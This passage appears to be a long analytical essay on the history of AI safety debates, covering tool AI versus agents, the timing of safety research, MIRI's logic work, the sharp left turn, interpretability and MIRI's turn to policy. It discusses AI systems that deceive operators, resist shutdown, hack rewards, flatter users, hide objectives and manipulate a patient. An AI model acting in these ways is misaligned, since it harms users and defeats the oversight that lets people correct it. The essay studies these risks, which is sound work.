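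Yudkowsky also argued that telling a program to help the user understand a plan can be dangerous, because the program needs some measure of success and may find a bad way to score well. In an example he took from a reader, someone asks an AI for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI answers that there is no cure, that the patient will certainly die soon, and that this prognosis is 99.999% reliable. The patient believes it and commits suicide. The answer gets a perfect score because its prediction came true and the disease is gone at no cost.

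This could not happen in Karnofsky's program as he described it, because his program scores the actions a patient might take, whereas the one in the example chooses its words by their effect on the patient. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a 2012 LessWrong thread, one commenter pointed out that a tool could predict either what will happen if people carry out a plan or what will happen if it prints the plan. If it predicts the effects of printing, printing becomes an action in the world, and the tool becomes an agent that acts through its readers. Designers have a reason to choose this second version, because a brilliant plan is useless if people misunderstand it or refuse to follow it. Karnofsky was right that a program can report without trying to influence anyone, but describing a program as one that reports does not ensure that it works this way.

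Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check a tool's advice. If someone asked the chess computer Deep Blue why a move was good, the accurate answer would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planner recommended a DNA sequence to cure cancer, nobody could confirm just by looking at it that the resulting protein would work. This difficulty is serious for plans that nobody can test safely or undo, but less so where an answer is hard to find and easy to check. Anyone can check a solution to a Rubik's Cube, Yudkowsky's own example, by making the 20 moves, and scientists could test a proposed protein in a laboratory. A tool is therefore much safer for problems whose answers are easy to test than for planning how to reorganise an economy.

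The rest of Yudkowsky's reply was about whether the institute had been negligent. He listed people who had thought hard about AI, including the pioneers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, and noted that tool AI had not been obvious to any of them as the solution. He also denied that most software makes suggestions. Cars change their fuel mix without the driver's approval, and trading programs buy shares faster than anyone could approve the orders. Some readers objected that this software is no more like a scheming agent than Google Maps is. They had a point, but the examples do show that engineers remove the human from the process when asking for approval is more trouble than it is worth.

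Neither man persuaded the other, but both made concessions. Yudkowsky accepted that a planner that did not modify itself would avoid one set of problems, and he did not completely deny that tools might be safer. Karnofsky accepted that nobody should expect the institute to answer every possible proposal, and that it might do good in other ways, such as raising awareness of the risk. But he still thought that if ordinary software development led to tools, safety would depend mainly on the developers' competence and care, and that it was unclear what outside specialists would add.

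Muehlhauser credited Karnofsky with not claiming that tools alone would be enough. If six careful teams built only tools, he wrote, a seventh could still build an agent and destroy the world. Karnofsky's proposal is stronger if tools are a temporary measure. The leading developers would then have to hold back from building agents only until their tools had helped solve the safety problems of agents, which is easier than getting everyone to hold back forever. The developers would still have to agree on what counts as a tool and trust safety advice they might not be able to check.

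### Why tools turn into agents

A system administrator who joined the discussion in 2012 said that at work he would write a program that answered a question and, once it answered reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible. He had learned to do this safely through long experience and many mistakes, but the results still sometimes surprised him.

The essayist Gwern Branwen turned this observation into a general argument in 2016. He argued that an agent that acts on its own is faster and cheaper than a tool that waits for approval, so companies and armies that use agents will tend to beat those that don't. He added that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations to spend time on can learn more than one that is given a fixed set of data. On this view, a ban on agents would mean giving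 up some capability as well as some convenience, so people would keep finding reasons to make exceptions.

The pressure to let AI act without human checks grows as AI gets faster. Suppose a job takes an AI 200 steps of five seconds each, or about 17 minutes. If a person spends one minute checking each step, the job takes 217 minutes, 13 times as long. If the AI becomes ten times faster, it can finish alone in less than two minutes, but with the same checks the job still takes more than 200 minutes, about 120 times as long.

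By late 2021 Branwen thought events had proved him right. He pointed to military drones, saying that promises to have a human approve every attack had collapsed within a decade. He also now thought the boundary between tools and agents was less clear than participants in the debate had assumed, because large language models seemed to develop some agency without anyone designing them to.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, offered a more detailed version of the hopeful view. In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, he proposed that advanced AI could take the form of "comprehensive AI services". Many systems would each perform a limited task, such as translating a text or designing a circuit, and some would help develop new services. Together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could, including speeding up AI research, without any of them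 having lasting goals of its own.

Drexler's proposal avoids a weakness in Karnofsky's because it allows some services to act. A delivery robot must move through the world, but it needs no plans beyond the delivery. Drexler thought the danger lay in open-ended goals, whereas Karnofsky had distinguished safer systems by whether they carried out actions. Critics replied that a single system that understands a whole project may do it better than a collection of specialized ones, so companies would again have a reason to abandon the safer design. They also worried that a network of limited services could pursue a harmful aim that none of its parts had. Drexler expected that people could prevent such collusion, for example by giving the systems different training and information and having them check one another.

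### How Karnofsky changed his mind

By 2016 Karnofsky was helping to lead the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In May he announced in *Some Background on Open Philanthropy's Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that the grant-maker planned to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority that year. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, published in September, he explained what had changed.

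His most important question had been why so few people with relevant expertise seemed worried about giving AI the right values. At first he guessed that the experts had strong reasons not to worry and were not bothering to argue with people who did. The difference between tools and agents seemed a likely reason. After getting to know AI researchers better, seeing how people received *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and hearing reports from a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico, he came to believe that no academic or other field could count as "the locus of relevant expertise".

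Karnofsky mainly changed his mind about what experts' silence meant. In 2012 he could take their lack of concern as a sign that someone had a good answer. Once he believed that hardly anyone had studied the question, he could infer very little from their silence. It doesn't follow that Yudkowsky had been right about planners, and people who cite Karnofsky's change of mind as a refutation of tool AI claim more than he did.

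In a longer document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that his views had also changed fairly dramatically on the importance of measurable results and feedback loops, which had been one of his standards for judging the institute. He later joined Anthropic, where, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking, he has worked on the design of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the dangers of more powerful models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had taken part in the 2011 phone call and said then that the concepts of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that they would most likely not apply to what actually happened.

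### What companies built

For a while, events seemed to support Karnofsky's view. The language models of the early 2020s produced text when asked and otherwise did nothing. In 2023, one participant in the debate judged that both sides had been fairly wrong, because AI had become more general than supporters of tool AI had expected but showed remarkably little agency. Another thought AI was plainly heading towards agents, and said he would consider himself very wrong if the best systems were still basically autocomplete five years later.

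It took much less than five years. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, a programmer published Auto-GPT, which was much like Tallinn's "master" program. It repeatedly prompted the model for the next step towards a goal and carried it out. Within days somebody had used a version of it to pursue the destruction of humanity. It looked up weapons and posted on Twitter, but the model was too weak to do any damage. By 2025 the leading companies were selling agents that wrote software and operated web browsers, and in 2026 their own researchers depended on such agents daily.

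Karnofsky was therefore wrong about incentives. He expected people to connect an AI to the world only once they were very confident it was safe, but people experimented with doing so right away, and companies followed while their models still made frequent mistakes. Branwen, Tallinn and the system administrator predicted this better. The history of self-driving cars is closer to what Karnofsky expected. Google's car project, now Waymo, tested cars for about a decade before offering the public driverless rides. Crashes are easy to see and blame on a company, and regulators can take its cars off the road. Developers evidently can be cautious about giving software control when its mistakes could hurt them, but they mostly were not cautious with language models.

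Karnofsky was partly right about design. Most agents still consist of a model that proposes an action and an ordinary program that carries it out, so engineers can put a human check between the two. Many coding agents can ask for permission before running a command, but many users turn these requests off. The separation inside the model is much less clear. He imagined a list of options with a score beside each, but developers train a language model as a single network, and nobody can simply read such a list from it. The model's explanation of a recommendation is also generated output, and may not describe how the model arrived at the recommendation.

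The popularity of agents does not show that tools would have been just as dangerous. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face suggests that tools would have been safer, because the attack depended on agents acting without a person approving each step. A person who had to approve the commands might have missed a subtle attack, but would have had a chance to notice that the target was a real company. The incident is also weak evidence against Drexler's hope, since OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately on limited tasks and they cooperated anyway. But it was not a fair test of his proposal, because he wanted systems with different training and information to check one another, and OpenAI does not seem to have arranged that.

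Yudkowsky's warning about explanations also has some support. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's chatbots, made it flatter users excessively and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI said it had probably caused this in part by giving more weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A system that only produced text had learned to influence its readers in a way that nobody intended, which was also the danger in the example of the patient. But the fault was visible, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Karnofsky hoped tools would allow this kind of correction, which may be harder with an agent that has already done something irreversible.

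The mistake that matters most for the value of safety research may be in Karnofsky's argument about recklessness. He divided developers into careful people, who would build tools and have little need for a theory of friendliness, and reckless people, who would build agents and ignore the theory. The companies that built agents belong to neither group. They took risks that he thought reasonable people would avoid, but they also employ safety researchers and use their methods, at least when these are affordable and do not ruin the product. His argument left out the demand these companies create for research on safe agents. They are much less likely to adopt a method that makes an agent slow or expensive, so the research has to produce methods they can use and still compete.

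## Was it too early to do useful research before powerful AI existed?

Safety research is useful to companies that sell AI agents only if it works on the agents they have. In 2010 nobody had such agents or knew how they would work. Some critics of the Singularity Institute concluded that its researchers could not tell which problems would matter for the machines people eventually built, and had nothing to test their answers on. Someone can make this objection and still accept that AI is dangerous and that safety research will one day be essential, because the objection concerns only how much of the risk early research removes.

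### The case for waiting

In a 2010 LessWrong exchange, one critic argued that a programme to stop asteroids, costing at most a few hundred million dollars, would probably reduce existential risk more than friendly AI research, even though asteroid strikes are very unlikely. Another reader asked what would have to change before the critic thought friendly AI was ready to be worked on, and how anyone could find that out without a small team studying it. The critic named no condition, but replied that the research had some value, though less than other uses of the money. The reader's question is a good argument for paying a few people to look into the problem, but a much weaker one for a large programme, because a small team might report that nobody can do much yet.

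In *Should I believe what the SIAI claims*, posted the same year, a donor to the institute called XiXiDu asked for the evidence behind its views. One reply was that people should work on friendly AI as fast as possible even if AGI might be a thousand years away, because nobody could guarantee that the deadline was not near. An unknown deadline is a reason to hurry only if early work would help, and the critics doubted that it would.

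Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University, made a technical case for this objection in an email debate with the institute's director. In the *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), he defined intelligence as the ability to adapt with too little knowledge and too few resources. He argued that the goals of such a system change with its experience, so its designers cannot make it safe by choosing its first goals carefully. He compared asking for a safe design to requiring parents to give birth only to babies who will never become criminals. In his view, designers have to educate the system, and they cannot work out how to do that until they know how it learns.

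Muehlhauser admitted that friendly AI looked impossible, but said that problems often look that way until someone discovers that they have been asking the wrong question. He expected an advanced AI to protect its final goals, since keeping them would make it more likely to achieve them. He also said that most problems on his list did not require knowing how to build AGI. For example, nobody could tell a machine what humans want, partly because humans do not know, but philosophers and AI researchers could start working on that immediately. A LessWrong reader argued that if making an AGI is like raising a child, as Wang believed, then the fact that many children grow up to be awful people is a reason to slow down capabilities research.

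Wang's view is closer to how developers now work. Developers shape a language model's behaviour mostly through training and learn what goes wrong by using the model. Muehlhauser's example has also held up, because training on people's judgments about which of two answers is better became a standard way to make chatbots helpful. But machine-learning researchers developed that method on real neural networks, so it supports his choice of problem more than his view that work on it could start before the systems existed.

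*Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* (2015) criticized the community's method more broadly, arguing that it drew firm conclusions about AI from thought experiments. Its author, who had been running a reading group on Yudkowsky's essays, held up asteroid research as a better model. Scientists had listed what they did not know, built telescopes to find asteroids' orbits, collected meteorites to learn their composition, fired projectiles at high speed to study impacts, and hit a comet with a probe. The author thought AI researchers should likewise run experiments on how agents represent the world and on which ways of confining an AI work.

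One reader replied that mathematicians make progress without experiments, and that a preference for experiments can lead people to study what is easy to test rather than what matters. Experimenters also need some way to decide which hypotheses are worth testing. The author agreed that a thought experiment can show people that they are confused, but said that only a real experiment should change their beliefs. This seems too strict, since an argument can expose a contradiction in what someone already believes. The comparison with asteroids also assumes that the dangerous object can already be observed. Powerful AI did not exist in 2015, but neural networks did, and researchers could have done many more experiments on them.

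### The case for starting early

Scott Alexander gave a detailed reply in 2015, after finding that most of his readers accepted that AI posed a danger but saw no point in working on it yet. He was over 95% confident in each of three claims: that human-level AI would come eventually, that far more capable AI would follow, and that humanity's survival would then depend on that AI's goals. He was only about 50% confident that useful research was already possible, and about 50% that it should start at once. His readers compared such early research to Alan Turing trying to prevent computer hacking in 1945, when he might have advised people to keep their punch cards in a locked box.

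Alexander answered that nobody was trying to write a conscience for a machine of 2075. Researchers were trying to understand problems that would affect many possible designs, and he described three:

- **Wireheading.** A system that learns from rewards may find a way to set its own reward to the maximum instead of doing its job. People with electrodes in the reward centres of their brains have pressed the button thousands of times an hour.
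- **Pascal's wager.** An agent that multiplies probabilities by payoffs will obey anyone who promises or threatens something large enough, however unlikely it is.
- **The evil genie.** A machine may carry out the literal words of an order, for example by ending hunger through killing everyone who is hungry.

He also argued against leaving these problems to later researchers. A design may work well until the system is capable enough to find its own reward mechanism, and by then nobody may be able to stop it. Experts' median estimate for human-level AI was 2040, only 25 years away, while philosophers had been discussing Pascal's wager for 345 years without finding a general solution.

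Wireheading is closely related to the reward hacking seen in today's agents. The evil genie has been less of a problem than Alexander expected, because language models usually interpret instructions as intended. Pascal's wager has caused developers little practical trouble so far, since today's models do not choose their actions by multiplying small probabilities by enormous payoffs.

The hacking analogy also favours the critics less than it seems to, because early theory can last for decades, even if it leaves most of the practical problem unsolved. In 1945 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved in a classified report that a code is unbreakable if its key is random, secret, as long as the message and never reused. His proof still holds, but it doesn't cover the faulty software and careless people that most modern hackers exploit.

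In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked when an hour of work on a distant danger does the most good. His main reason for delay was what he called nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years on the safety of self-improving AI may discover that they chose the wrong risk or the wrong approach, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Later work wastes less effort because people understand the danger better and have better tools.

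Ord countered that four kinds of benefit are larger the sooner people act. They can correct the direction of a movement before it has gone far, and improve their own skills and organisations. They can also recruit others, and he thought one early hour spent on this could well produce a hundred hours of later work. The fourth benefit concerns what he called serial depth. Builders cannot start the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth, and if research also consists of steps that must follow one another, a thousand extra researchers in the final year will not make up for a late start. Ord was least certain about this benefit, because the business examples he knew suggested delays of only a couple of years.

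He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much if done early. On those figures, an hour of movement-building was worth more than a hundred hours of technical research. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible, wins academic respect or keeps a movement alive.

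Ord later added a point from his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt that favours early technical work. If the danger comes sooner than expected, fewer people will have worked on it, so each extra year of work will matter more. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the danger arrives early, after 1,000 researcher-years of work, and an 80% chance that it arrives late, after 20,000. Suppose also that the value of an extra year is inversely proportional to the total done by then. A year of work done now helps in both cases, but a year saved for later helps only if the danger arrives late. The early year is therefore worth six times as much, if both are equally well directed.

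| Chance that the danger comes early | Value of a year of work now, compared with one saved for later |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 2 times |
| 20% | 6 times |
| 31% | 10 times |
| 50% | 21 times |

If nearsightedness makes early work only a tenth as useful, early work is still the better choice when the chance of an early arrival is above about 31%. People therefore disagreed about starting early partly because they disagreed about when AI would arrive. Ord used a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and inferred that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. Anyone who had predicted in 2014 that agents would be doing part of an AI company's research by 2026 should have wanted technical work to start much sooner. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that there is too little evidence to predict precisely when AI will transform the world,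 and considers how people should divide their efforts given this uncertainty.

### Can a machine trust its successor?

MIRI pursued its own research programme, which it called agent foundations, without waiting for powerful AI. Its researchers looked for a mathematical account of how an ideal agent should reason about a world that includes itself, hold beliefs about mathematics it has not yet proved, and make decisions. They often assumed unlimited computing power, because they thought that anyone who could not solve a problem even with it did not understand the problem well enough to trust a practical solution.

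One example of this work is the problem of how an AI can trust its successor. Suppose an AI acts only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It is deciding whether to build a more intelligent successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. It can't check the successor's actions one by one, because the successor will find actions that the original AI can't foresee. It has to rely on the general principle that if T proves an action is safe, then the action is safe.

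The principle causes a problem, though it looks harmless because the AI already bases everything it does on T. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that a system of this kind can establish "if T proves P, then P" only for claims P that it can prove anyway. To see what goes wrong if T contains the general principle, let P be the claim that pressing a certain button is safe.

1. A standard technique in logic produces a sentence L that amounts to "if T proves L, then pressing the button is safe".
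2. Suppose that T proves L. T can verify its own proofs, so it also proves that T proves L. Combining this with L, it proves that pressing the button is safe.
3. The reasoning in step 2 is simple enough to take place within T. So T proves that if T proves L, then T proves the button safe.
4. By the general principle, if T proves the button safe, then it is safe. So T proves that if T proves L, pressing the button is safe. But that is L itself.
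5. T has now proved L, so by step 2 it proves that pressing the button is safe.

The same reasoning applies whatever the button does. An AI that accepts the principle can therefore prove any action safe, even one that would blow up the laboratory, so its proofs can't show which actions are safe.

The AI can avoid this by giving its successor a weaker system. If it reasons with T plus the assumption that T is reliable, it can trust a successor that uses T alone. That successor can in turn trust only something weaker than T. An AI that starts with 100 extra assumptions of this kind can approve a chain of only 100 successors. Each successor has a weaker system than its maker, although the goal was to build better and better minds.

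MIRI's researchers then tried replacing proof with probability. In 2016 they published "Logical Induction", which MIRI described as a method for assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical conjectures before anyone can prove or disprove them. For example, someone who has not calculated a distant digit of pi should give each possible digit a probability of about 10%. The method treats probabilities as prices in a betting market and sets them so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. A reasoner that uses this method also develops sensible beliefs about its own future beliefs. The method needs far too much computing power for practical use.

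These are real results in logic, but they matter for AI safety only if they concern a problem AI developers will face. People trust cleverer colleagues without proving anything about them, and companies that use one AI to help build the next rely on tests and monitoring. MIRI's defenders can reply that proof was a simplified stand-in for any confident reasoning about a more capable mind, and that testing has a similar weakness, since a tester may not understand what the successor is doing. How to trust a more capable successor is now a practical question, but Löb's theorem creates the difficulty for machines that act on formal proofs, and no leading company builds its AI that way.

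### The sceptics of 2013

On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed MIRI's strategy with Karnofsky and two scientists from Stanford. Jacob Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics. MIRI (2014) published a summary that all five had approved, along with an edited transcript.

Karnofsky still expected advanced tools to make the hardest problems easier to solve later, if those problems turned out to be relevant at all. Yudkowsky replied that dangerous AI might arrive too soon after such tools, and that tools powerful enough to help might not be safe themselves.

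They also disagreed about whether developers had to design an AI for safety from the beginning. In MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky said that he had never had much hope of making a random AGI project's AI safe by bringing it research results 30 years later. He was thinking instead of a project that had taken safety extremely seriously from the start. Muehlhauser agreed, but added that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". Together these statements imply that the research would be useful mainly if a careful project, using a different design, beat everyone who took the easiest and fastest route. Steinhardt suggested that developers had more choice than this, because the more technical safety research people did, the later in development they could apply it.

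Yudkowsky's best argument, which did not depend on formal logic, concerned the limits of statistical testing. Steinhardt had more faith in such testing, and Yudkowsky agreed that someone who has drawn 1,000 good items from a barrel can trust the next one. But he argued that passing 10,000 simulated tests does not give the same assurance about an AI that then acts in the real world with much greater powers, because the conditions no longer match those of the tests. This worry applies to neural networks at least as much as to the machines that MIRI had in mind.

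Enough has happened since to compare several of their positions with the results.

| Subject in 2013 | The sceptics | Yudkowsky | Since then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic or statistics | Steinhardt: logical approaches are unlikely to scale up to human-level AI | Friendly AI needs lawful probabilistic reasoning and a transparent statement of its goals | The leading systems learn statistically and have no such statement |
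| A system that answers questions | Steinhardt and Amodei: relatively plausible | Really hard | Chatbots answer questions on nearly any subject |
| Seeing inside it | Steinhardt and Amodei: should not be too hard | Opaque at first and only partly transparent later | Language models are still mostly opaque |
| An AI that maximises smiling faces instead of happiness | Steinhardt and Amodei: implausible | A worrying type of failure | Mild cases, such as a chatbot that flattered users after training on their ratings |
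| Getting people to work on safety | Karnofsky and Amodei: relatively easy | Hard | Leading AI companies and several universities have safety teams |

The sceptics better predicted what kind of AI would succeed and how outsiders would respond, while Yudkowsky better predicted the faults it would have. However, his scenario of an AI covering the universe in smiling faces has not happened, and today's chatbots are much weaker than the question-answering machine he was discussing.

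Steinhardt and Amodei also thought that academics could work from a plain-English description of a problem, while Yudkowsky believed that MIRI would first have to make the problem so precise that it was 50% or 80% solved. In 2016 Steinhardt, Amodei and four colleagues tried the plain-English approach in the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". It described difficulties such as reward hacking and unintended side effects in terms familiar to machine-learning researchers, and many of those researchers began working on them.

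### The reviews of 2016 and 2017

MIRI had been slow to produce research that outsiders could evaluate. In a conversation with GiveWell (2011), it said it was still laying the groundwork for building a friendly AI, a project that might eventually cost several million dollars a year. Tallinn supported MIRI but knew little of its research, and he told Karnofsky that its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem, according to Karnofsky and Tallinn.

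Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work especially hard to judge, so it organised a review of five papers or results from 2015–2016 that MIRI rated among its best, all on agent foundations. Its technical advisers discussed them at length, and independent academics reviewed them anonymously. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and that this line of research could do little to reduce the risk from AI compared with other research it might fund. It likened the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

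Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support* (2016) also reports a consensus that the work was unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000 for the year, a third of the $1.5 million a year it had considered. Its reasons included the chance that the research would improve, MIRI's early explanation of the problem, and the value of having more people work on it. MIRI (2016) described the grant as the largest in its history and said it had a strong chance of renewal.

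Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) records a renewed grant of $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as the previous grant. One reason was a very positive review of "Logical Induction" by a highly regarded machine-learning researcher. A good review can show that the mathematics is better than the earlier reviewers thought, but not that it applies to neural networks, which they had also doubted. Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, wrote in his own 2017 assessment that he was sceptical that developers would make AI safe with a theory of this kind and had more hope of training systems to reason as people do.

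The two grants came to $4.25 million, a small sum compared with what was at stake. Given to GiveWell's charities, that money would save roughly 770 to 1,200 lives. Counting only people alive today, the research would do as much good if it lowered the chance of extinction by between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 7 million. Four years of serious thought about a neglected danger could plausibly have achieved that, but so could many other projects, and nobody can measure such a small change. The figure therefore supports making a modest grant more than it supports any particular research programme.

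### What survived deep learning

The 20-year period that Open Philanthropy's advisers considered ends in 2036. Halfway through it, all the leading AI systems are products of deep learning, so the condition under which the advisers expected MIRI's work to be of little use looks increasingly likely to hold. Developers do not write down a system's goals in a form that anyone can inspect, and the systems do not decide what to do by proving theorems about their own actions. The leading companies chose the fast route that Muehlhauser described, then looked for ways to make the resulting systems safer.

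The ideas that lasted best are mostly about how a system might behave rather than how it works. An AI may exploit the way people measure its success, gather resources that nobody meant it to have, resist correction, or behave well only while it is weak or being watched. Researchers can look for all of these in a neural network. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face in 2026, it already had terms for agents that seemed to want to know how the test scored them. This supports one reader's response to *Leaving LessWrong*, that experimenters need theorists to suggest hypotheses.

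Programmers deserve part of the credit, though, because they had already met wireheading in practice. One of Alexander's own examples was a program that was reportedly built to evolve better code and produced code that altered its own score. Machine-learning researchers would surely have noticed the problem again in larger systems. Early theorists probably made more difference with their work on deception, because a developer who judges a system by its behaviour could easily miss it.

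They also made a difference by attracting people. By 2022, according to *Practically a Book Review*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, AI safety had grown from the hobby of a few transhumanists into "a medium-sized respectable field". Ord rated this kind of early benefit most highly, and the mathematics may have contributed to it. Muehlhauser said in 2013 that technical work attracted very intelligent people more easily than strategy did and got MIRI a better hearing from academics. By his account, the theorems were valuable partly as advertising, a much more modest claim than MIRI originally made for them.

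Researchers in 2013 could have gone beyond pure theory by experimenting on simple learned systems that chose actions, without waiting for AGI or knowing how anyone would build it. A neural network had beaten its rivals by a wide margin in a major image-recognition contest in 2012, and at the 2013 meeting Amodei kept asking about systems of this type. He asked whether a friendly AI could safely include a visual system that Google might build within 10 or 20 years, if it had learned from data and nobody understood exactly what it was doing. Yudkowsky was fairly comfortable with using one as a component if it only classified images and made no decisions. He was much more worried about a learned system that chose actions and modified itself.

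## Can technical research help now that powerful systems exist?

Learned systems that choose their own actions, which worried Yudkowsky in 2013, are now ordinary products. Safety researchers can train them, test them and read much of the reasoning they write before answering. People who doubt the research can no longer object that there is nothing to experiment on, so they have turned to other objections. Some think that experiments on today's models miss the part of the problem that will matter most. MIRI, once the main advocate of this research, thinks too little time is left for it. Another objection is that donors might as well wait if AI will soon do the work better and more cheaply than people can.

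### Good results before a sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares argued that an AI's abilities will generalise further than its alignment, so that in situations unlike its training the abilities will keep working while the good behaviour breaks down. He imagined a team that trains an AI in many games and simulations. The AI learns to pursue goals described in English, let certain characters remove it from a game, avoid strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft and answer moral questions well. The team concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI becomes general enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology. It starts to resist being shut down and to deceive its operators when that helps. Soares called this moment a "sharp left turn".

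He expected a system's abilities to improve more reliably than its goals, because a system can learn the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully from many different tasks. Those lessons share a simple logical structure, much as the same laws of arithmetic apply to apples and to money, so almost any demanding training pushes a system towards them. Nothing comparable pushes its goals towards ours, since good thinking is useful for any goal. Instrumental convergence also works against a trained habit of accepting shutdown.

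Soares did not think this required an AI that redesigns itself, and he called the search for provable guarantees silly. He would have called an AGI "safe" if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thought the technical problem was about as hard as others that scientists have solved. He was pessimistic because almost nobody was working on the hard part. His objection therefore supports funding different research rather than none, but it is difficult to act on because MIRI's agent foundations programme had tried to solve the deeper problems, and Open Philanthropy's reviewers saw little use in the results.

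His main evidence was human evolution, which Pope considers a poor guide to AI training. The opposite case is that alignment generalises further than capabilities. A model that has read millions of judgements about right and wrong can condemn a plot it is much too weak to carry out, so its understanding of human values may be ahead of its abilities. Steven Byrnes reviews both cases in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) and tries to reconcile them, partly by asking how much autonomy and supervision each side has in mind, which does seem to be where they differ. If people correct a system throughout its training, they can adjust its aims as its abilities grow. A system that learns alone for long periods finds out whether its plans worked, but not whether anybody approved of them. Byrnes ends up mostly pessimistic.

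Soares predicted that systems would score better and better on measures of alignment before the left turn, creating a false sense of security. Rising scores are therefore not evidence against his view, a feature of it that he admitted was inconvenient. He said he might change his mind if he gained a technical understanding of intelligence or saw AI pass certain thresholds of ability without a left turn, but he expected to recognise those thresholds only when he saw them. AI agents now do part of their developers' research, and the misconduct that OpenAI reported in 2026 looked more like large-scale reward hacking than a sudden change of aims. Because Soares did not name his thresholds in advance, nobody else can tell whether these developments should have reassured him.

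### Looking inside the network

If good behaviour is weak evidence that an AI is safe, researchers can look for the causes of that behaviour instead. Interpretability is the study of a neural network's inner workings, and many people hope it will expose a deceptive AI that passes every ordinary test. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a French AI safety researcher, argued against this hope in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, had listed 20 ways the field might make AI safer, and Segerie disagreed with most of them.

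Segerie's general complaint was that people can usually get what they want from interpretability more easily by other means. For example, Nanda's list included the discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that help it continue a repeated pattern, as a sign that models may gain abilities suddenly during training. Segerie pointed out that ordinary performance measurements had revealed the jump, and that interpretability showed only which parts of the network appeared at the same time.

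Segerie also thought the field was far from being able to detect deception. Hubinger had described eight levels of interpretability, of which only levels seven and eight would help against a deceptive model, and Segerie put the field at level two. One well-known study explained why GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by later standards, prefers "Mary" to "John" as the next word in certain sentences. Although the study covered only a single word, Segerie estimated that explaining the whole circuit and the method would take a three-hour video.

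Better tools might solve that problem, but two of Segerie's arguments would still apply. First, if researchers find a feature (a pattern inside the network) that stands for a gun, the model may be dangerous or may simply be able to recognise guns. Segerie compared this to judging a substance by its individual atoms, when the danger depends on how they fit together. Second, a deceptive model may contain no plan for researchers to find. He quoted Hubinger's comparison with a factory cleaning robot, which has no plan for what it would do in a jungle. Similarly, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may not have considered it, but may still take the chance when one comes.

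Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, strongly disagreed in the comments on Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's essay. He thought Segerie was reasoning about new science in the wrong way, because breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. That is true, but supporters of any struggling research programme can say the same. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* has a better reply. It grants that Segerie had three valid general reasons for doubt, but points out that such a broad critique must show that interpretability would fail to improve safety noticeably in the vast majority of plausible futures. A donor can support work that will probably fail if it is cheap enough and has a reasonable chance of mattering.

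Researchers at Anthropic tested the idea in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to please the automated judges of its answers, even where it believed the judges were wrong. For example, it added chocolate to recipes that did not need any. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing about this aim. The three that could examine the network and its training data discovered the aim, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

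This result only somewhat weakens Segerie's claim that other methods will usually do better. The successful teams also searched the training data and probed the model's behaviour, so the experiment does not isolate what interpretability added. Segerie had predicted only that a company that found deception would be unlikely to have done so with interpretability alone. The teams also knew there was something to find. In the same month, Nanda's own team at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders, then the most popular tool for extracting features, did worse than a much simpler method at spotting harmful requests, and the team cut back its work on them. This evidence suggests that interpretability is useful alongside other checks but falls well short of the full inspection some supporters had hoped for.

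### Why MIRI turned to politics

MIRI started a second research programme in 2017 that involved much more engineering than its agent foundations work. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. According to MIRI (2024), the organisation began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and to move to governance research and raising public awareness in 2023.

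MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* gives two reasons. MIRI had become more pessimistic about humanity solving the alignment problem in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop frontier AI development for a very long time. MIRI explained in its longer strategy update that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median forecast for AGI was nine years away. The public's response had also surprised MIRI. Yudkowsky's article calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the most-visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week, and the US Senate majority leader opened a forum by asking participants how likely they thought doomsday was.

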